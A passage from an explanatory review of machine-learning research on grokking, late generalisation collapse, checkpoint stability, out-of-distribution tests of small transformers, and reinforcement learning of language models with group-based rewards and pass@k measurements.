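### The effect of LayerNorm

The size of the lag also depends on the architecture. LayerNorm is a component of most transformers that rescales each hidden state to a standard mean and spread. Truong compared a perceptron, a transformer without LayerNorm and the same transformer with LayerNorm added, and calculated how much of the total compression each had completed by the jump:

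(initial rank − rank at the jump) / (initial rank − final rank).

The result was 0.66 for the perceptron, 0.87 for the plain transformer and 0.25 for the transformer with LayerNorm. Adding LayerNorm therefore moved most of the compression from before the jump to after it. The comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. In a larger set of runs, the plain transformer still had a median lag of about 27,000 steps, but its rank at the jump was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final rank.

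Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and set the criteria for testing this in advance. A transformer that rescaled only its embeddings had completed 90% of its compression by the time of the jump, about as much as the plain transformer. Truong therefore rejected the explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

### Why other measures give different dates

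*Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally, so points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even in a space with 100 dimensions. The researchers estimated it by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

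They trained 16 small transformers on modular division and applied this estimate to the last layer's activations. The dimension dropped suddenly just as test accuracy rose. In some slower runs with less training data, it first spiked and then fell below its earlier level. The spike supports Truong's warning that a value measured at the jump can be temporary. The timing of the drop gives less support to a long lag, though activations and embedding weights may not simplify at the same time.

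*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) reports compression well before the jump. In perceptrons trained on modular addition, the effective dimension of the deepest layer's activations fell below half its initial value after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking took about 250,000 to 500,000. Much of the conflict with Truong may come from definitions, since Kazanskii dates compression by the first halving and Truong by the approach to the final low value. If a measure fell from 100 to 45 before the jump and from 45 to 7 after it, compression would be early by Kazanskii's definition and late by Truong's.

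Kazanskii also penalised variance in the activations outside a chosen number of directions. When this penalty began after 2,000 steps, the average time to grok fell from about 362,000 steps to about 7,000. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but shrinking the activations also lowers the penalty, so the experiment does not isolate dimension as the cause. Compressing the activations to eight directions or fewer made grokking slower and less reliable than milder compression did.

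A useful circuit may form before the jump, while the embedding around it keeps simplifying long afterwards. Truong cites work by Sivasankar (2026) that measured how well the frequencies in a modular-addition network were synchronised. This measure reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump.

### Test accuracy that falls again

Longer training can also undo generalisation. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer perceptron on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. They used no weight decay and made the initial weights eight times larger than usual. With 200 images per batch, they trained the network on each image about two million times. Test accuracy started rising quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around one million. By the end it had fallen to about 50%, although training accuracy was still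 perfect. Prakash and Martin call this fall anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happened without any change to the training set.

Prakash and Martin extended the experiment to a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). Its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Both networks became much worse but kept some of what they had learned. The paper describes them as collapsing back to chance, but guessing would give about 10% accuracy on the digits and less than 1% on the sums.

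The same three frequencies were the strongest in the modular-addition network's embedding throughout, but their combined share of its power rose from 28% before grokking to 89% at peak accuracy, then fell to 12% after the collapse. Even then, the network's scores, averaged over all sums, favoured the correct answer and followed those three frequencies. Prakash and Martin call the collapse catastrophic forgetting, but these measurements also fit a circuit that survives while other components override it, as happens on the plateau before grokking. The measurements come from only one checkpoint per stage, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

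### Can the weights reveal the collapse?

Prakash and Martin propose two warning signs that require no test data. Both use the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. These eigenvalues are the squared strengths of the patterns in W. In many trained layers, the density of large eigenvalues λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α), and a smaller α means the largest eigenvalues dominate more. According to the theory they use, α = 2 is ideal and a lower value means overfitting.

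Prakash and Martin look for the other sign by shuffling the entries of W at random. This destroys the patterns, so the eigenvalues should stay below a limit given by random matrix theory. An eigenvalue far above that limit is a "correlation trap". Shuffling doesn't change the individual weights, so a few extremely large ones can cause a trap, and they prove that a single weight is sufficient if it is large enough.

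| Measurement | Before grokking | Peak accuracy | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α, digits without weight decay | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Average α, modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Traps in first layer, digits without weight decay | 0 | 1 (2025 paper) or 0 (2026 paper) | 7.5 |
| Traps in first layer, digits with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Traps per layer, modular addition | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

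α moved in opposite directions in the two tasks, and in modular addition it had nearly the same value after the collapse as before grokking. It therefore cannot distinguish a network that has not yet generalised from one that no longer does. Traps are a better sign, but they also appeared in the digit network with weight decay, whose test accuracy slipped only slightly and then stayed near its peak. Finding a trap is not enough to diagnose a collapse.

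The evidence that traps cause the collapse is also indirect. In the digit network, the strongest pattern in the first layer came to resemble a particular digit, which suggests memorisation. A direct test would be to shrink the oversized weights and check whether test accuracy recovers. The adaptive optimiser may contribute to the growth of these weights, since it can keep moving them when the gradients are tiny. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with α below 2 in two open language models from OpenAI, but given how α behaves in these small networks, this is weak evidence about whether those models generalise.

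### In-context learning that fades

The digit network's training accuracy had already reached its maximum when its test accuracy fell. In other cases, a general solution is lost because another one fits the training data better. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data that a network could label either by using the labelled examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or by storing the labels in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to stored labels while the training loss kept falling. This happened in models of several sizes and on several datasets.

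The loss curve doesn't show this change because both strategies answer the training questions correctly. Their answers differ when the prompt pairs familiar items with new labels. A network that uses the prompt can give the new label, while one that relies on stored labels gives the old one.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that such strategies cooperate as well as compete. In its experiments, in-context learning persisted when the example in the prompt exactly matched the item the model was asked about. Whether in-context learning fades therefore depends on which strategy the data favour in the long run.

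### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which both strategies have exact formulas. Each prompt contains up to 15 noisy examples of a linear rule with eight unknown coefficients, and the network must predict the next output. The rules used in training come from a fixed set of M rules.

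The general strategy, ridge regression, estimates the rule from the prompt alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the example inputs, Y the outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other strategy memorises the M training rules and averages them, giving rule m a weight proportional to exp(−Eₘ/2σ²), where Eₘ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples. With the study's σ² of 0.125, one extra unit of squared error makes a rule's weight about 55 times smaller.

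Memorising helps most when the prompt is short, because three examples cannot determine eight unknown numbers but may be enough to pick out one of 16 known rules. When the rule is new, the memorising strategy can only mix the old ones.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights and tested them on newly drawn rules, which is an out-of-distribution test. The result depended on M:

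| Number of training rules M | What the transformer did |
|---|---|
| Very few | Went straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then switched to memorising |
| 182 or 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Approached ridge regression and stayed there |

With 16 to 128 rules, the network therefore performed best on new rules partway through training. Further training improved its fit to the training rules but made it worse on new ones.

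The researchers explain the switch with the free-energy formula described earlier. For intermediate M, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate than memorising, so the formula favours ridge regression first and memorising later. As M grows, the gap in loss between the two solutions shrinks and memorising becomes more complex, so the switch should come later.

Their measurements partly confirm this. The gap in loss shrank as predicted, and the estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M, passing that of ridge regression at about the values of M where ridge regression began to appear as a temporary solution. But the estimate stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because the trained networks only approximated the memorising formula. The theory also implies that the memorising solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, yet with 362 or more rules it never did during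 the experiment. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this was because the runs were too short, the networks were too small, or gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning in this respect.

The same trade-off does not explain grokking, as they point out, because there the later solution is the simpler one.

### Restarting from one checkpoint

Long runs reveal later changes only if researchers wait for them. The forked runs mentioned earlier instead test how far random batches can still change the outcome from a given checkpoint. Frankle and colleagues set out the method in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019):

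1. Copy the weights at step k.
2. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
3. Mix the two final sets of weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions: W(a) = (1 − a)W₁ + aW₂, with a going from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the error of each mixture. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its two ends.

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and the checkpoint is stable to SGD noise. Repeating the test for different k shows when a network becomes stable. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the main finding is that standard vision models become stable early in training. The timing also matters for pruning, because the sparsest subnetworks found by Frankle and colleagues' pruning method could reach full accuracy only if the full network was stable in this sense.

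Stability concerns the region of weights where training ends, and a barrier between two networks does not prove that they use different mechanisms. For example, in the two-weight network with output vwx, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

The lack of a barrier also doesn't prove that two networks would behave alike on other data. The linear networks described earlier differ only in the weights on an input that is always zero in the training data, so there is no barrier between them on that data.

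A checkpoint can also pass the stability test before its mechanism has settled. Two copies of Carroll and colleagues' transformer might fork from a checkpoint that uses ridge regression, switch to memorising at about the same time and end up in the same region. The test would count the checkpoint as stable, although training was about to replace its mechanism. To check whether the mechanism had settled, a researcher would have to compare the checkpoint's circuits with those in the two final networks, and test all three networks on unfamiliar problems.

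The set-up would also need to change for grokking. Truong's perceptrons and Nanda and colleagues' transformer were trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no data order to vary, and two copies of the same checkpoint would train identically.

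## Small models tested on unfamiliar problems

More than one rule usually fits a training set. If two rules give the same answer to every training question, the training loss is no lower for the right one. A held-out test can't distinguish them either, because its questions come from the same distribution. Only an out-of-distribution (OOD) test on which the rules disagree can distinguish them.

English questions are a well-studied example. To turn "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep" into a question, you move an auxiliary verb (a helper such as "does") to the front, which gives "Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep?" A network could get this right with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or with the hierarchical rule of English grammar, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The dog that doesn't bark does bite", the hierarchical rule gives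 "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?", but the linear rule gives "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?" If all the training questions resemble the first example, a network with the linear rule can score 100% on held-out questions of the same kind and 0% on questions where the two rules give different answers.

### A hierarchical rule that arrives late

Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail such tests. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute this partly to stopping training too early. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds per depth. The earlier studies had stopped when accuracy on familiar questions levelled off. At that point, average accuracy on the OOD questions was still below 40%, even at the best depth. With further training, that average reached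 80%, and several seeds came close to 100%. The score counts only the first word of the question. Choosing randomly between the two auxiliaries would score about 50%, so the early average suggests that the models leaned towards the linear rule.

Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, networks succeed on held-out examples only late in training. These networks already did so, but took longer to succeed on sentences with a different structure. Jeffares and van der Schaar, who doubt that grokking matters in practice, cite the result as evidence that out-of-distribution performance can improve after held-out performance has levelled off. The networks' average performance rose gradually, but individual networks may have improved suddenly at different times.

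The share of seeds that eventually passed 80% was highest at intermediate depths, and very shallow or very deep networks rarely or never did. Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would explain this. Weight norm and attention sparsity could not, because they grew at every depth. Tree-structuredness was a better candidate, because it was highest at the best depth. It measures how closely a network's computation can be approximated by one that combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. But the best-matching trees came to resemble correct English syntax in all the networks, including those that never generalised, so a recognisably correct structure was not enough for a network to generalise.

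### Data and seed decide the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the training questions the same and varied the other sentences, which the network only had to copy. They used 50 seeds for each version of the data. Copying a sentence does not show which auxiliary to move, yet the copied sentences determined which rule the network learned.

The rule the networks learned depended on whether the copied sentences contained centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause, as "that doesn't bark" does in "the dog that doesn't bark does bite". Without such sentences, the networks didn't learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 random seeds. When all the copied sentences had these clauses, the networks strongly favoured it. Accuracy on held-out questions was 100% in every case.

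Qin and colleagues attribute this to what helps the network predict the next word. If extra clauses come only at the end of a sentence, each verb stays close to its subject, and the network can predict it from nearby words. A centre-embedded clause can put many words between a subject and its verb, so the network predicts better if it keeps track of the main clause. It can then use the same information to form questions.

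The researchers also mixed the two kinds of copied sentence and measured how much each run's OOD accuracy moved between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where |T| is the number of checkpoints. Over 150 checkpoints, a run that jumps once from 0 to 1 has a TV of about 0.007, and a run that swings between 0.2 and 0.8 at every checkpoint has a TV of 0.6. A single jump therefore counts as stable.

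All the stable runs ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on the out-of-distribution (OOD) questions. With some data mixtures, such as one with 10% of sentences favouring the linear rule, the outcome depended on the random seed. Other runs kept fluctuating between the rules while their held-out accuracy stayed constant, so the instability was visible only on an OOD test.

A network can also be stable without having learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded sentences. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably learned the rule.

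Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to competition between parts of the training data that favour different rules. They report that without this competition, a network learns one rule straight away. Longer training may therefore help only where the data already contain enough support for the right rule.

### Why comparison transfers and composition does not

A network that can answer some questions by combining two facts, such as "Where was Marta's employer born?", may fail when the question uses facts it has only seen on their own.

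Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts but left 5% of those facts out of every training question that combined two facts. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on held-out two-fact questions was at most 9.2%. That accuracy was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on questions that combined two of the left-out facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

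The researchers then trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, as in "Is Marta older than Paul?" This also requires two facts, and the network again generalised only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had not been used in any comparison during training.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced hidden states with ones from altered questions and checked whether the answer changed. They also used the logit lens, which turns a hidden state from the middle of a network into token probabilities, as if it came from the last layer.

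For the two-fact question, the lower layers find Ito and the upper layers find his birthplace. The network therefore has to store the birthplace in both sets of layers, but nothing in training leads it to make the upper copy of a fact that is never used as a second step. On the OOD questions that the network got wrong, its middle layers still represented Ito correctly.

To compare two people's ages, the lower layers retrieve both ages at once, at different positions in the input, and the upper layers only compare them, so the model needs just one copy of each fact. The upper layers also receive few new inputs when a person is unfamiliar, because that person's age is one of the values already compared in training. Each attribute had 20 possible values, which makes 400 ordered pairs, and the training set held about 6,500 comparisons per attribute, or roughly 16 for each pair.

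Storage also helps to explain the delay. With 7.2 two-fact training questions for each fact they can draw on, a network that memorises everything has to store about 314,000 items. With 18 questions per fact, it has to store about 724,000. The circuit needs at most 80,000 in either case, two copies of each fact. Networks generalised sooner as the ratio of questions to facts rose, but adding entities at a fixed ratio made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its size, which modifies the idea of a critical dataset size. The two ideas are compatible, because the two-fact circuit has to store more as the data grow and the modular-addition circuit does not.

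### Making facts available to the second step

If the network fails because its upper layers lack copies of the facts, a network that has the facts available in those layers should succeed. Zhang and colleagues' extra training of the upper layers, described earlier, supports this. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried to get the same effect by changing only the training data.

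They kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and showed it every fact in an additional format. A placeholder token shifted the fact along, so that "birthplace" stood where a two-fact question has its second relation. The network eventually answered all the OOD questions, although the set-aside facts had never appeared in a two-fact training question. Leaving out parts of the new data showed what this depended on:

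| Change to the training data | Result on OOD questions |
|---|---|
| All facts also in the new format | Complete success, after a delay |
| Only the set-aside facts in the new format | Failure |
| All the other facts, but only some set-aside facts, in the new format | Partial success |
| All facts in the new format, but no two-fact questions | Failure, on held-out questions as well |

In the second row, showing the missing facts in the right position was not enough, which complicates the storage explanation. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the familiar facts must link the new format to the two-fact questions so that the network treats both groups of facts alike.

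The main experiments show that an ordinary transformer can pass this test, but they used only 200 entities. In a larger version, partial exposure to the set-aside facts produced no out-of-distribution success. The experiments also make the test easier, because all the facts have now appeared in the second-step position, though not in a two-fact question.

The alternative is to change the network to a looped transformer, which sends the hidden states through the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in those layers is available on every pass. Zhang and colleagues passed the hidden states through four layers twice, testing one design in the style of GPT-2 and another in the style of the newer Llama models. In this table, a fact is unfamiliar if the network learned it individually but no training question combined it with another fact.

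| Looped network and data | Only first fact unfamiliar | Only second fact unfamiliar | Both unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT style, symbols | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama style, symbols | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT style, sentences based on Wikidata | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama style, sentences based on Wikidata | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

These scores are far better than those of the ordinary network, whose accuracy was near chance whenever the second fact was unfamiliar. But the second fact is still the harder one in three of the four cases, and questions with two unfamiliar facts are even harder. On symbols, the Llama-style network's accuracy on these questions was 0.54, whereas it would have been about 0.82 if the two steps failed independently.

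### A grokking curve without the circuit

Layer sharing makes it possible for a network to succeed on out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, but we cannot tell from this whether the network has learned a general procedure. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such networks reach their answers and what they can do with facts added later.

The main network had shared layers and learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. The two-fact training questions left out 5% of the facts (2,000). The network fitted its training data at about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity (Ito, in the example) began to appear consistently in the middle layers on the OOD questions. The answers became accurate and stable only after 1 million steps, so for roughly 700,000 steps the network had the right intermediate result but did not use it reliably.

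He and colleagues then added questions that each joined one set-aside fact to one ordinary fact. They never added the test questions, which joined two set-aside facts.

| Added training questions | Accuracy on OOD questions | How the network reached its answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable after 1 million steps | Through the bridge entity |
| Set-aside facts in both the first and second steps | High within 0.3 million steps | Through the bridge entity |
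| Set-aside facts in the second step only | Rose late, as in grokking | Without a correct bridge entity in the middle layers |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning path forms early for the facts that training uses in combinations, and that grokking slowly brings the remaining facts into it. With enough two-fact examples, a network could get the same result without the long wait. There is fairly good evidence that the two training methods lead to similar networks, because the networks also handled newly added facts in the same way. But the faster method changes the test, because once all the set-aside facts have served in both positions, only the pairing in a test question is new, as in a held-out test. The comparison therefore shows a faster way to teach those particular facts, but not that a network can skip the wait when such examples are unavailable.

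The last row of the table shows how performance curves can mislead. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have called this network's behaviour grokking and might have assumed that the usual circuit had formed. He and colleagues call it "fake grokking". The absence of the bridge entity from the middle layers is not conclusive, because the logit lens could have missed it if the network represented it in an unusual way. The tests with new facts provide separate evidence that this network worked differently.

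### Facts added after training

For these tests, He and colleagues created 2,000 new facts by combining familiar entities and relations in ways the networks had never seen. This makes the test easier than one with new people and places. They then trained the networks further on the new facts, 8,000 of the old facts, and the two-fact questions that could be built from those 8,000. No training question combined a new fact with another fact.

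The networks with the circuit could use the new fact almost immediately if the question needed it in the first step. For example, if Marta moves to a new employer, Chen, and the network can already use Chen's birthplace in a second step, it only has to learn that Chen is her employer to answer the question about her employer's birthplace.

The networks failed when the question needed the new fact in the second step, although they still found the correct bridge entity. He and colleagues report that succeeding would take another period of grokking or much more training data on the new facts and their combinations. The "fake grokked" network did worse. It memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones, though it had matched the other networks on the original OOD questions.

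The failure in the second step is surprising, because sharing layers should make a fact available wherever the network needs it. The second pass may fail because its input differs slightly from the first pass's. In Zhang and colleagues' looped network, the hidden state for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state produced by naming that entity directly, compared with about zero in their ordinary network. If the network learned a fact recently from direct questions, it might not yet be able to retrieve that fact from the slightly different state. Researchers could test this by replacing the bridge entity's state with the one from a direct mention and checking whether the network then answers correctly.

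### Longer chains

Tests can also require a model to combine familiar facts in longer chains than it saw in training. Whether a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on how the researchers divide the data, not on the benchmark. SCAN, for example, is a benchmark for compositional generalisation, but *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) divides its commands at random, so the held-out test commands come from the same distribution as the training commands.

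In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on questions that required chaining facts together, adding longer chains only after the network reached 95% accuracy on held-out chains of the current length. One network, which used a varying number of passes, needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts. It then learned chains of up to 19 in comparatively few additional steps. This suggests that the network spent most of its training learning an operation it could repeat.

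Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on chains of at most 12 facts, then tested them on longer ones. A network trained with six passes through its layers managed chains of up to 14 facts, and one trained with eight passes managed up to 19. The networks needed more passes during the test than in training, and struggled on longer chains without the extra passes.

Too many passes through the loop also made the results worse. The gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer grew and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains. If the network had learned a perfect procedure, it would have kept the correct answer once it reached it. The researchers got better results with a rule that ends the loop once the prediction has nearly stopped changing and the network is confident in it.

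This experiment used only facts that had already appeared in combinations. Kohli and colleagues tested set-aside facts separately, using two-fact questions. A four-layer network that applied its layers once failed completely, as did an ordinary eight-layer network, but networks that applied the same four layers two or more times succeeded. The network that applied them four times succeeded only after its held-out accuracy had become nearly perfect, and long after it had fitted its training data.

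### What predicts success on unfamiliar problems

A jump in held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Both of Wang and colleagues' networks generalised late to held-out questions, but only the one that made comparisons passed the OOD test. A jump on one OOD test may not carry over to another. In the network without the expected circuit, it did not carry over to new facts.

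Finding a circuit is more informative, but the result depends on the method. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on a network trained on two-fact questions. While the network was still memorising, the lens recovered 92.1% of the bridge entities that came from ordinary facts. But moving the hidden state into another question almost never produced the answer that the moved entity should lead to until the network had begun to generalise. They conclude that being able to decode an entity does not mean the network can reason with it. Moving the state is the better test because it checks whether later layers can use what earlier layers have computed.

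Even then, the test supports a prediction only about the part it covers. A circuit may accept any bridge entity from the first step but have no access to the fact needed in the second, as happened in the networks of He and colleagues.

A network that behaves stably is likely to keep behaving the same way, whether or not it is right. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, runs that learned the linear rule were as stable as those that learned the hierarchical rule, but scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test. Instability on this kind of test is a useful warning because it suggests that the network has not consistently adopted one rule, but researchers can detect it only by running the test.

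The most useful predictions come from knowing what each part of a circuit requires and whether training has provided it. Wang and colleagues' explanation implied that an ordinary transformer can use facts in the second step only if they are available to its upper layers. When Venuto and Venuto changed the data to make them available there, the network passed the test it had previously failed. But the explanation was incomplete, because a variant that gave the new format only to the set-aside facts failed.

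## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of language models

The small networks in these tests learned everything from scratch. A pretrained language model already has many abilities when further training begins, so a jump in performance can mean that it has learned a new skill or started to use an old one reliably. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

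### Learning from groups of attempts

When a program can check the answers, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model makes N attempts at the same problem, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The program checks each attempt and assigns the reward.
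3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)
4. A gradient step makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 15/16 and each of the others has an advantage of −1/16. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no gradient to learn from. When the model succeeds with probability p, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and N = 16 that is 1.6%, so nearly all the computing time is spent on groups that provide no gradient.

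This scarcity alone can produce a plateau followed by a jump. Suppose success depends on a single choice, which the model gets right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is an adjustable score. Gradient steps on the average reward give dp/dt = p²(1 − p)², whereas supervised training on the correct choice gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)². The table shows how long each method takes, in the same units.

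| Rise in success rate | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 50% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 | 10.2 |

With reinforcement learning, the model's success rate is below 1% for 88% of the time, because the model learns only from successes and rarely succeeds.

### A puzzle language the model could not use

Researchers use pass@k to measure what a model can solve in repeated attempts. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over problems. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@128 is 72%.

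Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems with a pass@128 of zero. They turned Manufactoria, a computer game from 2010, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. A program in this language sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, it has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. The researchers then tried three ways of rewarding it:

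| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for programs that pass every test case | No progress |
| For the share of test cases passed | Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and levelled off; fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test |
| For the share of test cases at first, then only for passing every test | Under 1% success for about 450 steps after the switch, then a jump to nearly 100% |

The warm-up on partial credit raised the rate of complete solutions only slightly above zero, but that was enough that some groups began to contain one.

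This model was still failing on its training puzzles during the plateau, unlike the networks in the grokking experiments described earlier. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but the plateau looks more like the long initial search that occurs when a target gives little signal.

One of their changes to the training supports this reading. They saved the model's successful attempts and added as many as three of them to later groups of attempts at the same puzzle. The jump came earlier, as it should if a shortage of successes causes the plateau, but the success rate then rose more slowly than in the ordinary run.

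Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only some kinds worked. The model trained first on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. After training on the family that also involved matching patterns, it went on to master the target puzzles. After training on the other, which involved reading the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, its success rate on the target puzzles stayed low.

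The warm-up does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial scores rose a little, but the model never solved a puzzle. The jump recurred in a 14-billion-weight model from another developer and on the pattern-matching family. But the published settings list only one seed, and the length of the plateau could vary a lot between runs.

### Scores on harder, recombined and new problems

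To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, in which the model writes a program that calculates where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. Training covered six basic kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or a moving one, with 1,000 problems of each. After about 200 steps, the success rate jumped from near zero to about 70%. The researchers then tested the model on other problems:

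| Test | Difference from training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | None | 70–85% |
| Harder, first level | Tighter spaces and faster balls, for example | 50–75% |
| Harder, second level | The same, further increased | 15–50% |
| Harder, third level | The same, further increased | Under 10% |
| New combinations | Two features that training showed only separately | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new | Paths that repeat perfectly | Near 0% |

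The score on new combinations is the most impressive, because the model solved almost none of these problems before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes such combinations easy, since a program can merge a module for the moving container with one for gravity. The failure on repeating paths is more surprising, because these paths obey the same physical laws and a fully correct simulation would handle them too. The tests for these problems also check the ball's position at a series of times, which may make them stricter, but the result suggests that the programs worked only for the kinds of motion seen in training.

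The untrained model already solved some of the basic ball problems, which is why the researchers could train it without a warm-up. The ball simulation scores are therefore evidence of transfer, but they do not show how far a previously unreachable skill transfers. The evidence for a new skill comes from the puzzle language.

A jump in RL may also not last. When Sun and colleagues kept training on the pattern-matching puzzles, the success rate levelled off and then collapsed. This collapse was visible in the training curve, unlike the late collapse of the digit network. Sun and colleagues recommend stopping early or stabilising the training, but do not establish what caused the collapse.

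### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen existing skills?

Many researchers doubt that RL teaches language models anything new. According to Sun and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models did as well or better when both had many attempts. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RL can achieve.

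For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 95% and lowers the rate on B to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model no longer solves B at all.

The puzzle language is a clear exception to this pattern, since pass@128 rose from 0% to 100%. But a pass@128 of zero does not mean that success was impossible. If the test covered all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, which is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so it could always, in a literal sense, have produced the correct program. The partial credit also gave the model information that a reward for complete success alone would not have.

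The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. If a skill is new only when the base model could never have produced it, RL cannot teach a language model a new skill. Whether RL can find a rare success in a realistic number of attempts matters more to someone deciding whether to train a model. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can either sharpen existing skills or discover new ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the task.

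### Counting the groups that succeed

How many successes does a run need? Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a text game where they knew both the right action and how likely the model was to try it. The player has to leave a room blocked by an obstacle, such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest on 80% of tries. In 5% of cases the rule has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the rule has changed is

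π(k) = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If one try is left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. A good player therefore switches after two failures.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games and varied how often the games showed a switch at the right time. They then gave each model the same amount of RL and checked nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points.

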